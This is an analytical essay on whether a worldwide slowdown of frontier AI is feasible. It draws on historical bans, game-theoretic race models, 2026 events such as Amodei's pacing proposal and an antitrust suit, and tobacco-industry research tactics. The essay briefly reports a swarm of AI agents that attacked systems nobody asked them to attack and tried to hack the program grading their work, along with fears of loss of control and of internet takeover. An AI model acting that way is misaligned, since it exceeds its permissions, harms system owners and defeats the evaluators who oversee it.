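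The amount of CFC-11 in the air kept falling, but more slowly after 2012 than it should have. In 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter. Investigators from an environmental group then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019, researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

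China inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. Worldwide emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000 tonnes, much of which leaks from old foam and appliances. The violation had lasted about six years before scientists reported it, and most of it seems to have stopped within two more years.

Emissions of CFC-11 peaked in the 1980s at about 350,000 tonnes a year, so the illegal increase was less than 4% of the peak. It slowed the recovery of the ozone layer slightly but didn't prevent it, because the damage depends on total emissions. CFC-11 also stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years and mixes around the globe. This gave regulators an unusual advantage, because scientists in other countries could detect the illegal emissions without anyone's permission. Most users had no strong reason to cheat either, since they could buy substitutes, and richer countries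 paid poorer ones to switch.

### Edited babies and missing clones

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but carried no criminal penalty. A court instead convicted him of practising medicine illegally, and in December 2019 sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. China later made it a crime to start such a pregnancy.

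The experiment stayed secret for only about a month after the twins were born. A journalist found records of it in a public register of clinical trials, and He Jiankui, who wanted recognition, had already prepared videos announcing it. Several American scientists had known about his plans and had not reported them, although some had told him they disapproved. Scientists' shared disapproval did not stop him, but it did mean that the announcement ended his standing among them instead of making him famous, and no wave of imitators followed.

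Bans on human cloning have held even better. After researchers in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, most countries condemned or banned cloning people, and nobody has convincingly shown that a cloned child exists. A sect called the Raelians claimed one in 2002 but offered no proof. Ord credits moral norms and Sandberg emphasises low demand, but the danger of the procedure probably discouraged people too. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts, and parents who want a healthy child have much better options.

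*Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) argues that people could choose not to build superhuman AI, because humanity has already chosen not to develop other technologies further, including human cloning, heritable gene editing and advanced biological weapons. Cloning fits this description best. He Jiankui's experiment is an exception for gene editing, and the Soviet programme is a much larger one for biological weapons. The list is therefore better evidence that most people can decline a technology than that everyone will.

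### Lesser-known bans and abandoned projects

Sandberg also describes restrictions that failed without any single dramatic violation. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the export of strong encryption, which keeps messages secret, but programmers could send the code anywhere over the internet. Media companies have sued and prosecuted file-sharers around the world, but people still share files. Decades of drug prohibition have not stopped widespread use. Prohibition has drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs, while criminals have kept inventing new ones.

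Like the drug laws, any AI ban might stop law-abiding researchers first and leave much of the field to people who don't care about the law. Stopping those researchers is an advantage if they are the source of the danger, as many supporters of an AI moratorium believe, but it is a serious loss if they would mostly have worked on defences.

Some bans worked by controlling something that the technology depended on. A 2006 American law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites, though it did not outlaw online gambling itself. Players could still get around the law, but it kept a large industry from growing up around American customers. Restricting one source of money does little, however, if others can replace it. When Congress stopped federal funding for most research on human embryos, private donors and individual states paid for it instead.

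Governments have also banned a few weapons before anyone used them. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers, and the Red Cross called it the first such ban since an 1868 agreement on exploding bullets. States have largely kept to it, though some have developed lasers that dazzle people temporarily or blind sensors. In 1977 governments banned military weather modification, which the United States had already tried during the Vietnam War.

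Other technologies stalled without a successful ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up plans to scatter radioactive dust as a weapon, even though an attempt at a treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Governments cancelled Cold War projects to build nuclear-powered aircraft because of the cost and the risk of crashes. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for a long time because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

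### What the historical record leaves out

The record of these cases is too uneven to work out how often bans succeed. Technologies that nobody builds are harder to trace, because they may leave only a memo instead of factories, victims and archives. People remember the hydrogen bomb, for example, better than Teller's unbuilt design for a far larger one. Historians can also mistake restraint for a lack of promise, because it is easy to assume that an abandoned project would never have worked. The usual examples therefore probably understate how often people have held back.

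But many of the abandoned technologies were not worth much. Militarily useful weather control still doesn't exist, so states gave up little by banning it. A nuclear-powered bomber had to compete with missiles that were cheaper and didn't need a crew. Such cases are weak evidence that a government would give up something it expected to be decisive. Governments also tend to negotiate the bans they can most easily accept. Trager makes this point about biological and chemical weapons, which some powerful countries considered less effective than the other weapons they had.

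Secrecy also biases the record. In 1985 a historian could have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success with few known violations, because Pasechnik had not yet defected. Some bans that look successful today may also have been broken without anyone discovering it. This is less likely for a ban on something detectable from a distance, such as CFC-11, than for a ban on work that fits inside an ordinary laboratory.

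The nuclear cases are the most useful for judging AI, because states clearly valued the weapons and the evidence about who has them is fairly good. These cases show that many governments will give up a powerful technology under the right conditions, but a few will not.

### How frontier AI compares

Five conditions explain much of the difference between these outcomes. They overlap with Sandberg's general criteria but give more weight to why people wanted the technology. The ratings in the table are for a ban on building more capable AI. A ban on possessing existing models would rate much lower on the first two conditions, since anyone can copy those models.

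| Condition | Where it helped | Frontier AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Visible production | CFC-11, nuclear weapons | Fairly good, but getting worse |
| Scarce inputs | Nuclear weapons | Good, but getting worse |
| Available substitutes | CFC-11 | Disputed |
| Low military value | Biological weapons, weather control | Poor |
| Shared revulsion | Cloning, edited babies | Weak, though it could grow |

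**Visible production.** A large data centre is easier to find than a germ laboratory, but it looks much the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers. It also releases no gas that could be detected across a border. Trager makes a similar distinction for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. Building swarms of them takes the resources of a large organisation, while the software spreads by copying. AI production is currently more like that of nuclear weapons, but it becomes more like that of encryption as training gets cheaper.

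Advanced chips are the scarce input to AI most like enriched uranium, and fewer companies can make them than countries can enrich uranium. Chips also wear out and need replacing, which could make restrictions more effective over time. However, bomb-grade uranium has few civilian uses, whereas companies around the world already own millions of AI chips and use them for ordinary work. Restricting chips would therefore upset many more people than restricting bomb-grade uranium, and governments would be starting after most of the stock had left the factory.

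**Available substitutes.** Refrigerators work about as well without CFC-11. Aguirre argues that, similarly, people could get nearly all the benefits they want from AI systems below a fixed limit on compute, and that humanity could decide later to develop superhuman AI if some benefit required it. Companies that hope to automate most work would disagree, since a weaker model is a poor substitute for one that can replace a whole staff. Aguirre's case is more convincing for medicine or education than for a state that wants to stay ahead of its rivals. For such a state, the only adequate substitute may be an assurance that its rivals will stop too.

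**Low military value.** Military value is where AI looks least like the technologies that governments have found easy to ban. Trager expects autonomous weapons to be harder to regulate than biological or chemical weapons because armies think autonomous weapons will be more useful. But an uncontrollable superintelligence would threaten its own makers, as a contagious disease can. Zilinskas notes that Soviet planners who considered attacking China would have had to avoid smallpox, because it could spread to neighbouring countries. That risk did not lead the planners to give up biological weapons, since they could choose germs that don't spread from person to person. Leaders might similarly trust their engineers to keep an AI obedient.

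**Shared revulsion.** According to Aguirre, polls show that a strong majority of people oppose building machines smarter than humans. But this opposition is much weaker than most people's disgust at spreading plague. He Jiankui lost his career for editing the genes of human embryos, whereas a well-known researcher who announced a new superintelligence company could expect to attract investors. A serious accident might change attitudes quickly, but relying on attitudes is risky. Soviet scientists worked for years on biological weapons that most of the world found abhorrent, after officials told some of them that the Americans were doing the same.

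A ban doesn't need all five conditions. Cloning hardly needed inspectors, because so few people wanted it. CFC-11 was in demand, but users had alternatives and scientists could detect violations. Many states wanted nuclear weapons and had no real substitute except an ally's protection, so the main obstacles were scarce materials and pressure from the great powers. The ban on biological weapons relied almost entirely on governments not wanting them, so it was weakest when a government did.

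Frontier AI is most like the nuclear case, with strong demand and scarce inputs. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, instead of the 15 to 25 Kennedy warned of. If the danger from AI grows with the number of countries and companies that have it, a similar result would be a large achievement. Trager favours such an arrangement for autonomous weapons, in which a few states may develop them and share an interest in stopping the rest. But if one uncontrolled superintelligence could destroy everyone, even a single permitted builder might be too many. The nuclear powers would then have to accept a restriction that, for nuclear weapons, they have mostly imposed on others.

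## When companies and states gain from building

A restriction on frontier AI would most hurt those who lead in building it, chiefly a few American and Chinese companies and their governments. Each of them might prefer that everyone hold back rather than everyone race, and still choose to race. A two-player game shows how this happens and what could change it.

### A race between two countries

Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to build a powerful AI system without knowing what the other will do. For each outcome, the first number is how good it is for A and the second is how good it is for B.

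| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and nothing by holding back. So whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back don't solve it, because each country gains by breaking its promise. A penalty of more than 1 on anyone who builds would solve it, but nobody can reliably impose one on the United States or China.

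This version leaves out the danger of the technology. Suppose that if anyone builds, there is a chance q of a disaster in which every country loses 10, including any that held back. Each country then loses 10q on average.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −10q, 4 − 10q |
| **A builds** | 4 − 10q, −10q | 1 − 10q, 1 − 10q |

If B holds back, A gains by building only when 4 − 10q is more than 3, that is, when q is below 10%. Above 10%, A does best to hold back too. But if B builds, A faces the risk of disaster anyway, and building still leaves it 1 better off. So above 10%, the game has two stable outcomes: both hold back or both build. In his essay on restraint, Carlsmith compares this to a "stag hunt", in which hunters catch the stag only if they all take part, and each will go after a hare if he expects the others to leave.

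A's best choice now depends on t, the probability it assigns to B holding back. Compared with building, holding back leaves A better off by 10q − 1 if B also holds back and worse off by 1 if B builds. Holding back is therefore the better choice when t is greater than 1/(10q).

| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Confidence A needs that B will hold back |
|---|---|
| 5% | No amount is enough |
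| 12.5% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% |

At a 20% risk, each country will keep the bargain without being threatened if it has enough evidence that the other is keeping it. The confidence needed is 50%, so inspectors who raise A's confidence from 40% to 60% make keeping the bargain its best choice. A penalty of half a point for breaking the bargain would lower the confidence needed to 25%, but a great power may be able to ignore the penalty.

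Early warning helps even when the danger is small. If B finds out in time that A is building, B will build too, and A will get a payoff of 1 instead of 4. Early warning also helps in the original game, provided B can catch up before A's lead becomes decisive.

Carlsmith also considers a case in which each project has a separate 20% chance of causing the disaster. Two projects then carry a 36% risk, and if B builds, A gets −2 by holding back and −2.6 by building. With these payoffs, holding back is A's best choice whatever B does, as long as each project's chance of causing the disaster is between about 11% and 89%. Two developers who use similar methods would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the second project would add less risk than it does when the chances are separate.

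None of it works if the two countries disagree about the danger. If A's leaders put the risk at 20% and B's leaders put it at 5%, B will build regardless, and A will build because it expects B to. An inspection agency can show A what B is doing, but it can't persuade B's leaders that the technology is dangerous.

### How racing affects safety

Developers also choose how carefully to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team builds and chooses only how many precautions to take.

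Each of n teams has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

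If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n on average. These effects balance at

s = μ ÷ (e × n),

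or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, and when ability counts for less.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 2 and the highest enmity, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | No team knows any ability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
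|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more information both make the race more dangerous. When every team knows the others' abilities, the leader drops any precautions that would let the runner-up overtake it. If its ability is 0.3 higher than the runner-up's, it can take only 30% of full precautions. Reducing enmity makes the race much safer. With e at 0.5, the three risks for five teams fall to 20%, 44% and 45%.

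Extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own ability. Weak teams then take the risks, while strong ones feel able to be careful. With more teams, a weak one is less likely to win. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

The finding about information concerns what teams know about each other's ability, so it does not count against safety inspections. In the model, teams cannot check each other's precautions, which a safety agreement would require. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. An inspector could confirm that a company follows its safety rules without telling rivals how good its next AI system is. AI companies currently do something closer to the reverse, since they publish test scores on release and keep most of their training process private.

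### The national case for racing

President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, 2026). The reasoning is that AI able to do AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. The leading country might then design new weapons, cripple its rival's computer networks or find and destroy the rival's nuclear forces. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, is also concerned about what kind of government gets there first. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

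If these arguments are right, the game's payoff is higher for building alone and lower for being left behind. How much the payoffs change depends on whether AI could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told the podcast interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a state whose AI did this could threaten and dominate its adversaries in ways no other state could. But Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the leading state would need to be confident that it would not suffer unacceptable retaliation, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

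Ord replies that approaching such a lead would be dangerous. If the United States were close to a technology that could neutralise China's nuclear weapons or bring down its government, China would have a strong reason to attack before the technology was finished. A missile shield that made an opponent's arsenal useless would give that opponent the same reason. He thinks people who favour getting there first often forget to ask how the other side would respond.

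Even a small risk of attack can make restraint the better choice. Suppose a lone builder gets 4 if left in peace and −10 if its rival attacks. Even if the AI itself poses no danger, building alone is worse than mutual restraint once the chance of attack passes about 7%. But the rival has to notice in time, and attacking a nuclear power could be suicidal. Patell and Guest report that analysts differ widely on how likely such a war is, and that fear could start one even if a decisive lead turned out to be impossible.

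Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, and Guest, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask how the United States could reassure its rivals without giving up AI. Under their strategy of restraint, it would persuade other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. The United States would do this out of self-interest, since a war with China would be ruinous even for the winner. They cite times in the Cold War when the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning.

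Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. First, the gains from breaking it could be far larger than any penalty the country had accepted beforehand, so an aggressive government could behave well until it had the advantage. Second, even if one president's promise is sincere, China can infer little from it about how the next president would behave, or how the same president would behave with overwhelming power. Leaders keep public pledges partly because they fear the embarrassment of breaking them, but American voters might not punish a leader who broke one to a foreign adversary. Patell and Guest therefore also look at measures that would make an attack difficult or impossible, rather than only penalize it. Some of these measures would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. The most effective ones might depend on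 technology that doesn't exist yet.

They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which China is unsure whether a decisive lead is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would use it. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. Even complete reassurance would not change q, though, because a country can sincerely promise not to misuse a system and then fail to control it.

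### What China's leaders have said

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published the essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the name Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. It says that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival, and that no country could contain such risks alone.

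The essay doesn't call for slowing AI development. It criticises unnamed countries for repeated export controls, which it blames for falling trust between the great powers. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a shorter article drawn from the essay, recommends keeping AI under human control and setting safety red lines, but starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief.

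jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion, and some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. Four days after the essay appeared, and a day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. The Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

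In the game, the essay is evidence about how large China's leaders think q is. If they think the danger is real, the two countries are more likely to be in a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. But the essay gives the United States much less evidence about whether China would hold back.

### The money already committed

Companies have financial reasons to keep developing AI. Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft filing to US securities regulators, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. xAI raised $20 billion in one funding round to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is roughly $50 billion.

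AI companies can justify spending on this scale only if their sales keep growing quickly, so they have a strong reason to keep releasing better models. Chip suppliers, data-centre builders and lenders now depend on the same growth, so they too would oppose a slowdown.

Slowing down together would cost companies much less than slowing down alone. If every company spent less on new models, each could keep selling its current ones without losing customers to a better product. Much of the pressure to keep building comes from rivals, and a rule that bound them all would remove that pressure.

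Amodei accepts that competition can cause a race to the bottom, but thinks companies can also start a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he tries to do this through recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. The method suits practices that attract staff or customers at moderate expense to the company, but it is less likely to persuade a company to delay its main product.

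### Two sets of rules under pressure

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to suspend the timetable for two years. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed its own delay, until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on those dates.

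The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, so lobbying was not the only cause of the delay. But the Commission also presented the delay as part of a wider effort to make European business more competitive. The separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier AI, had already begun in August 2025 and were not postponed.

In the United States, the companies complained mainly that every state could write its own rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would burden American developers and help China. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then failed to get a similar measure into the annual defence bill, and in December 2025 Trump issued an executive order instead.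 He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order can't cancel a state law, however, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month.

The companies also disagreed with one another. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political fund of more than $100 million for candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic supported state laws, including SB 53 and RAISE, and in February 2026 gave $20 million to a group backing pro-regulation candidates.

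Both sets of rules survived this pressure. Europe postponed its rules but kept them, and legislators of both parties opposed the American effort to override the states because they wanted their states to keep the power to act. Delay may still be a serious loss, since a rule written for today's systems may not suit the systems in use when it takes effect.

### Companies that ask to be slowed down

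A company worried about its own technology can act alone in two ways, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead" and "dropping out of the race". If it is ahead, it can use its lead to do safety work, but only until its competitors catch up. If it drops out, the other companies carry on.

Anthropic made a similar point in June 2026. Its *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, and warned that AI able to build its own successors could make loss of control more likely. According to The Jakarta Post's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), the company thought a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but said that if one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, a sceptical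 commentary, quotes Anthropic as saying it expected to slow down or pause if systems existed to verify what others were doing and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Anthropic's pledge resembles a player's strategy in a stag hunt, where holding back is worthwhile only if others do too. The pledge requires no sacrifice from the company until somebody builds the verification systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes what the company wants as an extremely complex form of arms control. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the necessary tools.

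Amodei went further in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

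1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He called this "pacing" and said it did not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety research. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right," and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call for pacing and said he would admit evaluators too.

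Chinese state media took the proposal as an attempt to keep China behind. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared it to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. Amodei had given them some grounds for this view. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he opposed any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and supported limits on the chips China could buy. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that Chinese developers might need to speed up, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. Thorbecke argues that both countries should slow down and that their companies and researchers need direct channels for sharing safety information.

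On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. None of these promises restricts how fast a company may develop AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign.

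In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. Amodei wants development to continue at a controlled speed, while Ord wants it to stop at some point until there is a good case for going on.

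Admitting evaluators is the best evidence of sincerity the companies have offered, because it exposes them to embarrassment whether or not their rivals do the same. It also provides some of the confidence that the game requires. But an evaluator inside an American company can't tell anybody what a Chinese company is doing, and may have nothing to enforce if the American company has promised only to be careful.

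### The antitrust suit

An agreement between competitors to slow down may be illegal. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies reduced the value of their subscriptions by breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors are not allowed to decide among themselves that competing is too dangerous.

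The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei wrote that the government might need to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The court will have to decide whether a series of public endorsements amounts to an agreement. Altman could have meant that OpenAI would improve its own safety, which it could do without permission.

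The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety. On this view, a legislature may impose a slowdown, but companies may not agree on one among themselves. This distinction makes sense because companies that can agree to delay a dangerous model can also agree to delay a cheaper one. But companies that want to slow down together must then wait for a law, and passing a law takes longer than developing a new model.

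### When regulation is good for business

Regulation can sometimes help companies profit. People fly partly because they trust the inspectors, and a hospital or bank may be more willing to buy an AI system that an independent body has tested. The White House accord refers to building trust with customers and the public. A serious accident at one careless company could bring harsh rules or lost sales for the whole industry, so careful companies have a commercial reason to want minimum standards.

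Rules can also protect established companies from competition, because a large company can spread the cost of audits and lawyers over billions of dollars in sales, while a new one can't. In the extreme case, called regulatory capture, regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses leading American companies of using talk of AI risks to raise barriers to entry. The newspaper is defending Chinese industry, but some Western analysts share part of the concern. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, published by the British think tank Chatham House, argues for taking Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

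Pacing could protect the leading companies even if nobody intends it to. Amodei writes that a coordinated approach would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone slows by the same amount, the leading companies stay ahead and the others have more trouble overtaking them. This makes the leaders more willing to accept a pacing rule, but it also gives everyone else a reason to distrust it.

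The details of a company's proposal are better evidence than its motives. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the federal rules that Anthropic proposed in June 2026, under which a government agency could block dangerous models. The rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Small companies would be exempt, and so would a model like DeepSeek-R1, which took less than half the threshold amount of computation. These thresholds don't look designed to crush small competitors. But Anthropic also wants to eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on what models can do, because dangerous models will become cheaper to train. That would make sense for safety, and it would also bring the leading companies'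 cheapest rivals under the same rules.

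## How industry-funded research can delay regulation

A company that would lose money from a new rule can lobby against it or fund research that makes the rule look unnecessary or premature. Legislators usually want evidence of harm before they act, so the company can keep selling its product while the harm seems uncertain, without having to prove the product safe. AI companies also fund universities and institutes, but the tobacco industry is the best-documented case because lawsuits forced cigarette makers to release internal documents.

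### The tobacco companies' research committee

By late 1953 several large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. On 14 December the heads of nearly all the big American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The historian Allan Brandt says in *Written Direct*, his testimony for the US government in a later lawsuit, that they had stopped meeting as a group in 1939, after a conviction for price fixing. They now feared the news about cancer more than antitrust law.

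The tobacco executives wanted a committee for public information. John Hill, whose public relations firm they hired, thought a campaign that only called the harm from smoking unproven would look self-interested. He suggested they sponsor research instead, and they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. In January 1954 it placed a "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, promising to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

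A retired cigarette executive chaired the committee, an employee of Hill's firm with no scientific background ran it, and industry lawyers oversaw its work. Its scientific director, the geneticist C. C. Little, called himself "an ultraconservative about cause and effect relationships". The committee spent most of its research money on the basic biology of cancer and on possible causes other than smoking, such as heredity and the environment, and very little on what cigarette smoke contains or what it does to smokers. Chemists at the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds were studying the smoke privately, and by 1959 they had identified eight compounds in it that caused cancer in mice.

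Whenever health authorities warned about smoking, the committee called for more research. This was hard to argue with, because scientists who were sure that smoking caused cancer wanted more research too. In 1957, a group convened by four American health bodies called for further study but judged the evidence good enough to start considering public-health measures. The committee treated unanswered questions as a reason to wait, which could justify delay indefinitely because some questions always remain. A 1972 memo from the industry's lobbying body, quoted by SourceWatch, described the strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

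In 1964 the US surgeon general's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, and cigarette packets carried warnings from 1966. It is hard to say how much sooner this would have happened without the industry's research committee. Brandt considers the evidence to have been overwhelming by 1959. Judge Gladys Kessler, ruling in the government's lawsuit against the companies (*U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, 2006), dated the scientific consensus to 1964, though she also found that they had been falsely denying the link since the 1950s. Smoking was common among doctors and legislators, and the companies gave generously to politicians, so regulation might have been slow anyway.

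According to Landman and Glantz (2009), political and administrative tactics that Philip Morris called "sand in the gears" delayed a US government assessment of passive smoking by two and a half years, until December 1992.

Kessler ruled that the companies had defrauded consumers, and Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2009) records that an appeals court sent back only four specific issues. The fraud lay in what the companies told the public. For instance, they denied that nicotine is addictive, although CNNMoney (2006) reports that their own documents showed they knew it was. But an industry can also influence the evidence without falsifying anything, by choosing the research questions, choosing whom to fund, publishing selectively, supplying experts to lawmakers and lending respectability to self-regulation. Campaigners could use the same methods,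 but the European Environment Agency points out that they are expensive, so most of the examples involve companies.

### Choosing the questions

The tobacco committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, a respected researcher at the National Cancer Institute who showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work was sound and probably saved lives, but it also helped cigarette makers, because each additional proven cause of lung cancer made it easier to dispute the role of smoking.

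The sugar industry set up a research foundation in 1943, and the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director in 1954. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a study of the industry's internal documents, describes how sugar companies worked with officials planning a US government programme on tooth decay, which launched in 1971. The programme looked for ways to limit the harm sugar does to teeth, rather than ways to get people to eat less of it. In the same period, the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help it plan a less hazardous cigarette. This was sensible because the companies knew the product and would have to manufacture any safer version. But a government hoping for a safer cigarette has less reason to discourage smoking.

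Scientists could take tobacco money, believe that smoking kills, and still spend their careers on questions that posed no threat to cigarette sales. In *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe*, Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues (1991) surveyed researchers with grants from the committee's successor, the Council for Tobacco Research. The council was spending $18 million a year, yet 93% of those surveyed strongly believed that smoking causes most lung-cancer deaths, according to Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes*.

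### Choosing whom to fund

Scientists often disagree about how to measure something, and a sponsor can support those whose method already gives the answer it wants. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) call this industrial selection. Their main example is a group of drugs that doctors prescribed in the 1980s to prevent heart attacks by suppressing irregular heartbeats.

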